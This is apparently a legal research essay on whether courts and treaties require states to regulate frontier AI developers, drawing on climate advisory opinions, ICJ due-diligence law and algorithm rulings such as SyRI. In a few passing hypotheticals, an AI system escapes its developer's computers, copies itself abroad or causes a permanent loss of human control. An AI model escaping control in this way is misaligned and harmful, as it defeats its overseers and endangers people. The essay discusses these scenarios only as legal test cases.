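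This rule suits frontier AI fairly well, since a government can license and inspect a company on its territory. It is harder to apply when a Californian company trains a model in a data centre in another country, because each state could say that the other had control. If criminals in a third country misused the model, their decision would also come between the developer and the harm. The causal link would be shorter if a system escaped from the developer's own computers. The words "potential victims" suggest that people need not wait for a disaster, but the court does not seem to have applied the rule in a binding judgment yet, let alone to harm that had not happened.

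OC-23/17 also made the precautionary principle part of the duty to protect life, a general rule that the European Court has not stated. A claimant would still have to persuade the Inter-American Court to apply the rule to a non-environmental danger.

The opinion's best-known holding is less useful for AI. The judges recognised an autonomous right to a healthy environment, which protects forests, rivers and seas "even in the absence of the certainty or evidence of a risk to individuals". They have since applied this right in binding judgments. The court's president recounts in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López* (Hernández López, 2025) that in *La Oroya v. Peru* (2023) the court held Peru responsible for failing to supervise metal processing that polluted a town's air, water and soil. The case resembles the European judgments on dangerous activities, and the victims lived in Peru, beside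 the source of the pollution.

### A stricter form of due diligence

Chile and Colombia asked for the second opinion, OC-32/25, which the judges adopted on 29 May 2025 and published on 3 July. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025), more than 600 people and organisations from around the world sent over 260 written observations, more than in any of its earlier proceedings.

In the official summary, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the judges derive a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. Each person has a right to live in a climate system free from dangerous human interference. States must protect people's rights against climate change with enhanced due diligence, which includes duties to:

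- assess the risks thoroughly and in detail;
- take ambitious preventive measures to avoid the worst scenarios;
- use the best available science;
- keep monitoring the effects of the measures they take;
- regulate and supervise companies' own due diligence;
- cooperate more closely with other states, for instance by sharing technology.

States must pass laws that make companies look for harm to human rights and the climate throughout their value chains, and must require them to disclose their emissions and take steps to reduce them. States must also discourage undue corporate influence over regulation, and assess the climate effects of projects that could produce significant emissions before approving them. CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), a summary by a legal organisation that gave Chile and Colombia technical support, adds that the companies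 whose emissions create the greatest risks should face the strictest rules. Similar duties for AI could require companies to disclose the results of safety tests, and require a safety assessment before a company trains a new model.

But the judges raised the standard because of established climate science, which they took mainly from the IPCC. Their criteria for the best available science include peer review, openness about uncertainty, and published data that others can use to reproduce the findings. Much of the evidence about the most capable AI models comes from the developers' own tests, which outsiders often cannot repeat. A claimant could respond that states must also produce the information people need to identify threats to their rights, so a government should obtain the evidence and publish what it can. The court imposed that duty for climate change, but the reason for it applies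 at least as well where companies hold most of the facts.

The court's guidance on access to justice would more directly help someone suing over AI. The court told states to move towards broad standing in environmental cases and to let people who live abroad sue over cross-border damage. It also said that judges should interpret the rules of evidence flexibly and may reverse the burden of proof when one side has much better access to the facts. Hernández López dissented in part from this passage and objected, among other things, to its treatment of evidence and causation.

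The right to a healthy climate also belongs collectively to present and future generations. States must share the burdens of climate policy fairly and find ways to represent future people's interests in climate decisions. In *Neubauer*, by contrast, the German judges held that nobody could assert rights on behalf of people not yet born. The difference may be smaller in an actual case, because the Inter-American system requires an identifiable victim, as Hernández López points out. She was writing about rivers and forests, but the requirement would be just as much of an obstacle to a claim on behalf of people born after an AI catastrophe.

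### The prohibition on irreversible damage

The court went furthest when it held that a peremptory norm forbids human conduct that may irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. People cannot enjoy their rights to life and health without a functioning planetary ecosystem.
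2. Peremptory norms already protect some of these basic rights.
3. Those norms would achieve nothing if states could lawfully destroy the conditions for life.
4. Courts should interpret the law so that it achieves its purpose, so the prohibition on destroying those conditions must be peremptory too.

The vote was four to three. *When climate reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pincowsca Cardoso Campos, 2025) reports that the three judges who voted against, Hernández López, Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto, also opposed recognizing nature as a holder of rights, which passed by the same margin.

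Hernández López argued that a norm becomes peremptory only when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as peremptory, and that states have not accepted this one. Environmental treaties, including the Paris Agreement, leave governments considerable discretion. Environmental law also permits some damage after an impact assessment, whereas the peremptory ban on torture allows no exceptions. She would have accepted a more modest rule, that states owe all other states a duty to prevent irreversible damage. The International Court of Justice took that position on greenhouse gas emissions a few weeks later, without calling the duty peremptory.

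Pérez Goldberg noted that the court's *La Oroya* judgment of November 2023 had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a norm, and she found it hard to see how states could have reached a consensus so soon afterwards. Cerqueira, in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*, notes that three judges had already argued in that case that the norm existed. All three were still on the court in 2025, so the change may be due more to a fourth judge's vote than to anything states had done.

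In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), Markus Gehring, an international lawyer at Cambridge, defends the result. He concedes that the court did not follow the International Law Commission's method for identifying peremptory norms, but thinks the requirement of acceptance should be looser when human life on Earth is at stake. He also lists governments from several continents that had argued for such a norm before the International Court of Justice, and acknowledges that others had argued against it there. The dissenters have the stronger argument about current law, since states create peremptory norms by accepting them and the majority mostly showed why states ought to accept this one.

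As worded, the norm would cover few AI catastrophes. It protects the "vital balance of the common ecosystem", and the court's examples are the loss of primary forests, mass extinction of species, lasting pollution, and disruption of the carbon and nitrogen cycles. The norm would cover an AI system that wrecked the biosphere, but probably not an engineered pathogen that killed most people or a permanent loss of human control, if these did no ecological damage.

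The reasoning applies to more than the wording covers. If states may not destroy the ecosystem because all human rights depend on it, they may not allow human extinction either, since nobody would be left to have rights. But this argument would also apply to nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. States have thus tolerated at least one danger of that size without accepting an absolute prohibition, and they have agreed on much less about AI than about nuclear weapons.

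### Portuguese children in Strasbourg, and a complaint in Geneva

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Six young people in Portugal had complained that 33 European states were exposing them to heatwaves and wildfires by doing too little about climate change. They had to explain why states such as Norway or Germany owed any duty to people living in Portugal.

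The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states control the emissions on their territory and that those emissions harm people in other countries, but it declared the complaints against the 32 other states inadmissible. Under its case law, a state has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it controls a territory or a person there, and controlling a source of emissions is not enough. The judges reasoned that otherwise states would owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world and could not foresee how far those duties went. They observed that OC-23/17 rested on a different notion of jurisdiction, which the European Court had never adopted. The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts.

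The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted the Inter-American rule in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee held that a state has jurisdiction over children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions, the emissions are causally linked to the harm, and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. It accepted for the purposes of admissibility that the children had already suffered significant harm, but rejected their complaints because they had not first gone to court in the five countries.

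The European Court's concern about unlimited duties applies less strongly to AI in one respect. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a rule based on control over the source would make each state answerable to everyone, whereas very few states host a frontier developer. Those few would still owe a duty to the whole world, but the same regulation would protect residents of Lisbon and London, so including people abroad would add little to the state's burden. It would, however, multiply the number of possible claimants, which the European Court is anxious to limit. The Court would probably apply *Duarte Agostinho* to AI without much hesitation.

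### Claims from Chile, Portugal and Kenya

For a person who lives outside the developer's country, the choice of body matters more than the theory of jurisdiction. This table shows which complaints such a person could bring against three states with leading developers:

| Body | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court | No: has not accepted its jurisdiction | No: outside the region | No: outside the region |
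| Inter-American Commission | Yes, but it can only make recommendations | No | No |
| European Court | No: not a party | No: not a party | Party, but *Duarte Agostinho* stands in the way |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | No: never ratified the child rights convention | No: has not accepted complaints | No: has not accepted complaints |
| UN Human Rights Committee | No: has not accepted complaints | No: never ratified the Covenant | No: has not accepted complaints |

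The resident of Portugal could sue in a British court. If that court refused her a fair hearing, she could complain to the European Court, which treats people who sue in a state's courts as within that state's jurisdiction for such complaints. But it would not let her complain that Britain had failed to protect her life.

A Kenyan can use the African human rights bodies only against African states. Hernández López mentions that the African Court has a pending request for its own climate opinion. That opinion will not bind the countries where frontier developers are based, whatever it says about people abroad. A Kenyan child could complain to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about France, which accepts its complaints procedure and is home to the AI company Mistral, but she would have to go through the French courts first. Mistral is also not usually counted among the leading developers.

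Chile accepts the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, but this helps a Chilean only in a case against Chile. The court counts twenty states that accept its jurisdiction: Argentina, Barbados, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay. None of them hosts a leading frontier AI developer.

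The Chilean could, however, petition the Inter-American Commission against the United States. The Commission applies the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man to members of the Organization of American States that have not ratified the Convention. In 2011 it found that the United States had violated the rights of Jessica Lenahan, a Colorado woman whose estranged husband abducted their three daughters. The police had not enforced her restraining order, the girls died, and the US Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional claim. The Commission recognised a positive obligation that American constitutional law largely rejects. It could also excuse a petitioner from suing in the United States first if American law offered no remedy.

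Lenahan lived in the United States and had named the man who threatened her children. The Commission has also upheld a petition by Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian, but the United States was holding him at Guantánamo Bay. Someone in Chile who feared an AI catastrophe would need the rule from OC-23/17 to establish jurisdiction, and would then have to show a violation. In 2006 the Commission declined to process a petition by Inuit in Alaska and Canada over American emissions because it found that they had not provided enough information to show a violation.

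The Inter-American Court of Human Rights says that all members of the Organization of American States should take account of OC-32/25, because its standards come from the Declaration and the organisation's charter as well as the Convention. The United States has long held that the Declaration is not binding, so it would treat both opinions as persuasive at most.

Neither opinion concerned AI, and no Inter-American body seems to have taken a position on catastrophic AI risk. The Commission's special rapporteur for freedom of expression has examined automated content moderation, but that raises different problems. Chile could ask the court, as it did on the climate, for an opinion on whether a state that hosts an AI developer owes duties to people abroad. Nobody would have to prove that they were a victim or sue in American courts first.

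## The International Court of Justice on preventing cross-border harm

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's main court, applies customary law. That law binds the United States and China even where they have joined no human rights treaty, whereas an opinion from the Inter-American Court would carry little weight with either government. On 23 July 2025 the ICJ advised that every state must exercise due diligence to keep activities on its territory from seriously harming the climate. States owe this duty mainly to one another, so a resident of Chile would need her government to bring a case.

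### How the question reached The Hague

Law students at the University of the South Pacific started the campaign for an advisory opinion, according to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld. Vanuatu took up the idea with a core group of 17 countries, and the UN General Assembly adopted their resolution by consensus in March 2023, as UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023) reports. The Assembly asked the court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow when a state's acts or omissions have caused significant harm.

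States and international organisations made more than 250 submissions, a record for the Court. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, the opinion was the fifth of the Court's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous, although judges attached twelve opinions and declarations of their own.

### The duty to prevent harm

The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) traces the duty to prevent cross-border harm to two old disputes. One was *Trail Smelter* (1941), in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited this rule to serious cases where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

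*Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the ICJ found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

In the climate proceedings, the Court concluded that the duty to prevent environmental harm applies to global problems, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only damage that passes directly from one country to another. The Court relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that states must also respect the environment in areas that no state controls.

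A risk of significant harm triggers the duty, even before any harm occurs. The Court considers the likelihood and severity of the harm together, and expects more of a state as either increases.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether a state can breach the duty before any damage occurs. Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer at the University of Toronto, notes that some of the Court's earlier judgments seemed to require damage, but argues that breaching a duty to prevent harm does not depend on causing it. The opinion mostly supports her. In paragraph 433, the Court says that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. A government could still cite paragraph 429, which describes the wrong as "actions or omissions causing significant harm", to argue that damage is required, but paragraph 433 addresses the question more directly.

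### What due diligence requires

Due diligence concerns a state's conduct, so a state that has done everything it reasonably could is not responsible if harm occurs anyway. For climate change the Court called the standard "stringent". It expects a state to:

- pass laws capable of preventing the harm, enforce them and monitor the results;
- actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and serious the harm is;
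- use readily available technology to reduce the risk;
- take account of international standards, including some that are not binding;
- respond to plausible signs of danger without waiting for full scientific certainty;
- assess the environmental effects of particularly significant projects in advance;
- notify and consult other states where this is necessary to prevent the harm.

A rich state must do more than a poor one, and a state without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may have an excuse.

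Some governments objected that private companies produce the emissions and that international law does not attribute a company's conduct to a state. The Court replied that the state's own failure to regulate the companies is the wrongful act. Under the same reasoning, the United States could not escape responsibility in a case about AI merely by pointing out that OpenAI or Google had trained the model.

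States must also make good-faith efforts to cooperate on some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude a treaty. A state that complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith has probably met most of its duties under customary law. A state that is not a party to them and does not cooperate in an equivalent way bears the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. The United States could be in that position because the Trump administration has withdrawn it from the Paris Agreement.

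The Court found that climate change can impair the rights to life, health and the home, and that a healthy environment is a human right essential to the others. States must therefore protect the climate, which may include regulating companies. The Court did not decide when a state owes these duties to people abroad, a question on which the European and Inter-American courts disagree.

### Many polluters, one injured state

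Several governments argued that the ordinary rules of responsibility could not be applied to harm that every country has helped to cause. The judges answered that scientists can calculate each state's contribution to emissions and that an injured state may sue one polluter without suing the others.

Causation matters only when the injured state seeks reparation. It must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The Court separated the question of whether climate change caused a given drought or flood, which science can often answer, from the question of how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which a court must decide case by case. Some governments wanted the Court to presume causation. It refused, but it also declined to call causation impossible to prove.

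A state in breach must still perform its original duty. It must stop the wrongful conduct, which could mean repealing a law, and may have to guarantee non-repetition. If it has caused damage, it must make reparation, for example by restoring ecosystems or paying compensation. Because all states share an interest in the atmosphere, even an uninjured state may demand that another stop its breach, though it cannot claim compensation for itself.

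### What the judges left open

The Court did not say which states are in breach, from what date they should have acted, or how much anyone owes. A commentary published by Columbia Law School criticizes the Court for stating principles in abstract terms and glossing over the most contested issues. The commentary also draws on Judge Georg Nolte's declaration about what the opinion means for the legitimacy of courts. Judge Julia Sebutinde objected mainly that her colleagues had failed to address climate justice, according to Verfassungsblog. In a joint declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland said more than the Court had about the duties of states that produce fossil fuels.

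The opinion covers producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels as well as burning them, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility between the country that produces oil and the country that burns it. The same question would arise between a country where a company trains an AI model and a country where someone misuses it.

The General Assembly welcomed the opinion in a resolution on 20 May 2026, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to allAfrica (2026). India, Nigeria, Qatar and Turkey were among the abstainers, according to 24 Chasa's *Общото събрание на ООН подкрепи становище на Международния съд*. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), had sponsors including the Netherlands, Singapore and Ukraine. It calls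 on states to take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate, according to dpa-AFX's *UN General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). The American delegate objected to its "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels, in 24 Chasa's translation.

The European Court of Human Rights cited the opinion three months after it was issued, in the Norwegian oil case, when it set out what an environmental impact assessment must cover. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the General Assembly's resolution will become a reference point for further litigation. The African Court's climate opinion, which the Pan African Lawyers Union requested in May 2025, was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

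### Harm that does not pass through the environment

Like the Inter-American norm on irreversible damage, the duty in the 2025 opinion protects the environment, so it would probably not cover an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. A government suing over AI would therefore need a broader version of the duty.

One possible source is a set of draft articles on hazardous activities that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They never became a treaty, but the ICJ quoted the commentary on them in its opinion. The articles cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, and they count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that a state must address, which fits catastrophic AI risk well. But they apply only to activities that could do harm through their "physical consequences", such as running a chemical plant whose poison could drift across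 a border. Training a model has no such consequences abroad until someone uses the model's advice or the model takes control of a machine. A government could argue that a blackout is physical even if a digital command caused it, but no international court seems to have ruled on this.

*Corfu Channel* is the more promising precedent because it does not concern the environment. Its weakness is that it requires a state to have known of the danger. Albania knew of particular mines in a particular strait, whereas a government that has read warnings about AI knows only of a general danger. A government would be in roughly Albania's position if it learned that criminals had stolen a model capable of helping them make a pathogen, or that an AI system had copied itself onto foreign computers. It should then at least warn the countries at risk. A duty to license all frontier AI development would go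 far beyond anything the Court required of Albania.

### The dispute over cyber operations

States have argued for years about whether *Corfu Channel* applies to hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre, says that it does, and that a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for other states' rights. The Dutch government took a similar position in 2019. In "*Cyber Due Diligence*" (2021), the international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue that a patchwork of existing duties to protect applies to computer networks. They reason that general rules cover new technology unless states exclude it, so nobody has to prove a special rule for cyberspace.

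In 2021 the British government rejected a specific customary rule requiring states to prevent cyberattacks from their territory. It pointed out that a UN group of governmental experts wrote in 2015 only that states "should" not knowingly allow their territory to be used this way, and called this a voluntary norm. The United States has also said that it does not see enough state practice to support a general obligation. A practical objection is that a government required to prevent every attack from its territory might feel obliged to monitor everyone's internet traffic.

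The climate opinion supports Coco and Dias's argument a little, because the Court applied an old duty to a new problem over the objections of several governments. However, the Court could rely on an earlier ruling that extended that duty to the global environment, and it has never ruled similarly on computers. Even the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. They thought a state must act against operations it knows about, which would cover an escaped system but not the training of a model that might escape.

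Druzin and colleagues go further, writing that a state "clearly" has to address any threat to life that arises on its territory and reaches another country, including threats from AI. They rely on the Inter-American Court's ruling about environmental damage, but no court has taken this step, so "clearly" is too strong.

If the ICJ did extend the duty to AI, it might not apply the stringent standard it set for climate change. The Court justified that standard partly by saying that the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". A government could more plausibly demand that the host state do what due diligence requires while the facts remain uncertain: investigate the danger, have the most capable models assessed before release, and tell other states what it learns. Causation might be easier to prove than in a climate case, because few states host frontier developers, but reparation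 would be worth little after a catastrophe.

### One state against another

Suppose Portugal wanted to sue another country for failing to regulate a frontier AI developer based there. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends such disputes to the Court, or by each making a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction.

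Both of the old cases could be heard only because the states involved consented. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate over the smelter, and Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a letter. An American or Chinese government is very unlikely to consent to a case about AI. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it over its support for armed rebels, and China has no general acceptance in place. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty closest to the subject, complaints go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

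Britain and Portugal both have declarations in force. But Britain's excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, such as Kenya and Vanuatu. It also requires six months' written notice of a claim and lets Britain add new exclusions with immediate effect, so Britain could block a case about AI before Portugal was able to file it.

If Portugal won despite these obstacles, the judgment would bind Britain. The Court could declare that British regulation fell short of due diligence and require Britain to correct it, probably leaving Parliament to choose the measures. It could also order provisional measures while the case was pending, but only against a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. Portugal would have much the same difficulty showing such a risk as the neighbours of the Swiss reactors had. If Britain disobeyed the final judgment, Portugal could turn to the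 Security Council, but Britain has a veto there.

### Asking the Court about AI

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an opinion on any legal question without the consent of the states concerned. In 1994 it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful, although most of the nuclear powers opposed the request. Other UN bodies may ask only about matters within their own work. The Court refused to answer a similar question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization because it fell outside that organization's work. A request about AI from UNESCO, for example, would therefore be riskier than one from the General Assembly.

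One web search and one news search found no proposal to ask the Court about AI, though two searches could easily have missed one. A request might win enough votes in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a forty-member scientific panel on AI, with China and Russia in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The American delegate said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. But supporting a panel commits a country to very little, whereas an opinion could impose duties on any country that hopes to build advanced models, including China.

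Supporters would also need a reason to involve the Court. The United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), part of a handbook on the General Assembly's work for peace, presents the climate request as a response to a systemic global challenge that affects peace and security, a description that would also fit AI.

The question could be what existing international law requires states to do to prevent the most capable AI systems on their territory from seriously harming other states and their people. An opinion could settle whether the duty of prevention covers harm other than environmental harm, and whether *Corfu Channel* requires a state to act before it knows of a particular attack. It would not bind the United States or China, but a judge in The Hague or Strasbourg could rely on it when deciding what a government owes its own residents.

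The request could also backfire. In the climate opinion, the judges repeated that they can only state existing law and may not anticipate new rules. They had three climate treaties and decades of scientific reports to draw on, and nothing comparable exists for AI. If they found that no customary duty yet covers AI, governments could cite that finding to defend their inaction. The new panel's reports may in time give the judges some of the scientific basis they had for climate change, which is a good reason not to hurry the request.

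## The SyRI ruling on a government algorithm

No court seems to have ruled on whether a state must control frontier AI, but several have ruled on software that states use. On 5 February 2020 the District Court in The Hague, which had given the first judgment in *Urgenda*, ruled against System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. The judges never learned how SyRI worked and counted that against the government. That reasoning would appeal to anyone suing over AI, but SyRI was the government's own tool, whereas private companies build frontier AI.

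### From linked files to a risk report

Dutch authorities had been linking their files to catch fraud for years before SyRI. In a 2005 project, they compared household water use with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. In 2014 SyRI gained a statutory basis, which let public bodies search their combined files for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law.

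The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that the authorities could use, including data on work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

Each project went through the following stages:

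1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to use SyRI for a particular project.
2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Software compared the coded files with a risk model, a set of indicators that were each worth a number of points. Less probable indicators earned more points.
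4. If a person's total reached a fixed threshold, the foundation decoded the file and sent it to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who removed false hits and decided whom to investigate.
5. The minister issued a risk report on each person they selected. The participating bodies could use it, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

A report on someone could stay in a register for two years. The authorities had to announce each project in the official gazette, but did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. The government also kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It gave only a few examples of suspicious signs, such as having several lock-up garages and registering many vehicles in a short time.

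The authorities launched five projects under the statute, including two in Rotterdam and one each in Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Rotterdam abandoned its trial in the summer of 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

### The claimants and the UN rapporteur

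Those who sued in March 2018 included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court let the four organisations sue under the Civil Code provision that Urgenda had used. It did not let the writers sue, because they had not shown any concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives. They could hardly have done so, because the government told nobody whose data it had processed. As in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the case went ahead only because organisations could bring it.

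Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted an amicus brief supporting the claimants. He was concerned that SyRI singled out poor people and minorities. *The Dutch SyRI Case*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, reports that he accused the Netherlands in a press release of building "a surveillance state for the poor".

### Why the statute failed

The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, which Article 8 protects. It therefore had to show that the interference was necessary in a democratic society, and that the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The judges allowed parliament some leeway but examined the law fully, not just for obvious errors.

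The judges agreed with the state that fraud was costing the Dutch social security and welfare systems hundreds of millions of euros, and that the government was entitled to use new technology against it. They also agreed that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI would be effective, and they rejected the claim that the statute allowed officials to collect data at random.

The judges then turned to *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for indefinitely keeping the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people whom no court had convicted. That court had said that a state "claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Hague District Court acknowledged that the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer but held that it had the same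 responsibility. People can hardly judge how a system like SyRI affects them, so the law has to protect them from abuse.

The claimants suspected that SyRI used self-learning software, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not check this description because the state had chosen not to give them the model or any other verifiable information. They relied on ministers' statements to parliament and assumed that SyRI did not currently use such software, but noted that the statute would have allowed it.

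They found the statute "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", mainly for these reasons:

- Nobody outside could check how officials had chosen and validated the indicators, so a person had little means of contesting a risk report.
- The authorities did not have to tell people that they had processed their data.
- No independent body decided beforehand whether a project needed all the data. Each participant assessed only its own files, and the committee advising the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.
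- The state did not assess the effects on privacy separately for each project.

The judges did not require the government to publish everything, and said that other legal safeguards might have compensated for the secrecy. One such safeguard could presumably have been an independent inspector with full access to the model. An AI company could likewise keep its technical secrets from the public if a regulator could examine them.

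The court saw a real risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with poverty or an immigrant background. It could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk, so it did not find that SyRI discriminated against anyone. It also did not decide whether the system broke specific rules of EU data protection law, including the ban on certain fully automated decisions. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

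The judgment declared the provisions on SyRI not binding on the four organisations and the people they represented. It did not order an immediate halt to the system, although a UN press release reprinted in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) says it did. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

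### A protester in Moscow and police data in Germany

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the state would not say whether it had used facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and later arrested him on the metro. He believed they had used facial recognition, but Russian law did not require them to record its use.

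The Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin, because nothing else explained how quickly they found him and the government neither denied his account nor offered another. It found a breach of Article 8 because the police had used a highly intrusive technology over a minor offence, holding a peaceful protest without prior notice. It expressly did not decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) reads *Glukhin v. Russia* as leaving room for the technology if the law provides detailed rules and safeguards.

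The Dutch judges had drawn a narrower conclusion from secrecy. They found that the state had failed to justify SyRI, but did not assume that it worked as the claimants alleged. The Russian police knew whether they had used facial recognition, so their government's silence suggested that they had. A government that has never examined a private AI model may be silent because it knows nothing about it, so a court could not infer from that silence that the model is dangerous.

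In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, dealt with software that could become more powerful later. The case concerned two state laws that let the police analyse their stored data to prevent serious crime. Police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year, on a platform based on software from the American company Palantir, while Hamburg had never used its power.

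The judges held that such analysis interferes with people's rights separately from collecting the data, because it can reveal new things about them. The interference is more serious if the software is prone to error or discrimination, or if the connections it makes are hard to retrace. The Hesse and Hamburg laws did not limit the methods or the amount of data, and both permitted self-learning systems. The constitution therefore allowed such analysis only to avert an identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests, such as life, but neither law required such a danger. The court declared the Hamburg provision void and let the Hesse provision remain in force temporarily, with restrictions.

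The Federal Constitutional Court judged the laws by what they permitted, so it did not matter that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This is a useful precedent for regulating ahead of a technology, but it depends on having a statute whose permissions a court can assess. A police law sets out what officials may do with better software, whereas no similar text shows what a private company's next model will be able to do. Under the collider ruling, a claimant would therefore still have to explain how that model could cause a catastrophe.

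The civil liberties organisation GFF, which was behind the case, could bring it without waiting for the police to investigate someone. Its lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026) that people can challenge a law on secret surveillance directly, because they often never find out that the police have watched them.

German legislators have since written new laws. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why the legislators have made so little use of the court's advice on limiting the interference. North Rhine-Westphalia now lets its police use self-learning systems and train AI on police data. *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW* (2026) reports that the state's data protection commissioner doubts that this is constitutional. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) reports that complaints against two of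 the new laws were already pending in September 2026. No ruling on them seems to have followed.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a private company's secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used the data. If a company claims that this information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose. A judge could examine an AI developer's safety tests in the same way. However, the customer relied on an EU regulation that applies directly to companies, and that regulation gives nobody a right to know how dangerous an AI model is.

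### From the state's own algorithm to a company's model

To use the SyRI ruling against a government that leaves AI developers unregulated, a claimant would have to do four further things:

1. Establish a positive obligation. The Dutch state had to justify SyRI because it was itself interfering with people's privacy. A developer's conduct is not the state's, so the claimant would need another basis, such as the dangerous activities doctrine.
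2. Prove a risk. SyRI had interfered with people's rights as soon as it processed their data, so the judges did not have to predict anything. An AI claimant must show a serious enough danger before the state has to explain its inaction.
3. Hold the state responsible for not knowing a company's secrets. The Dutch government had the risk model and withheld it, whereas a government without AI rules may never have seen the evidence.
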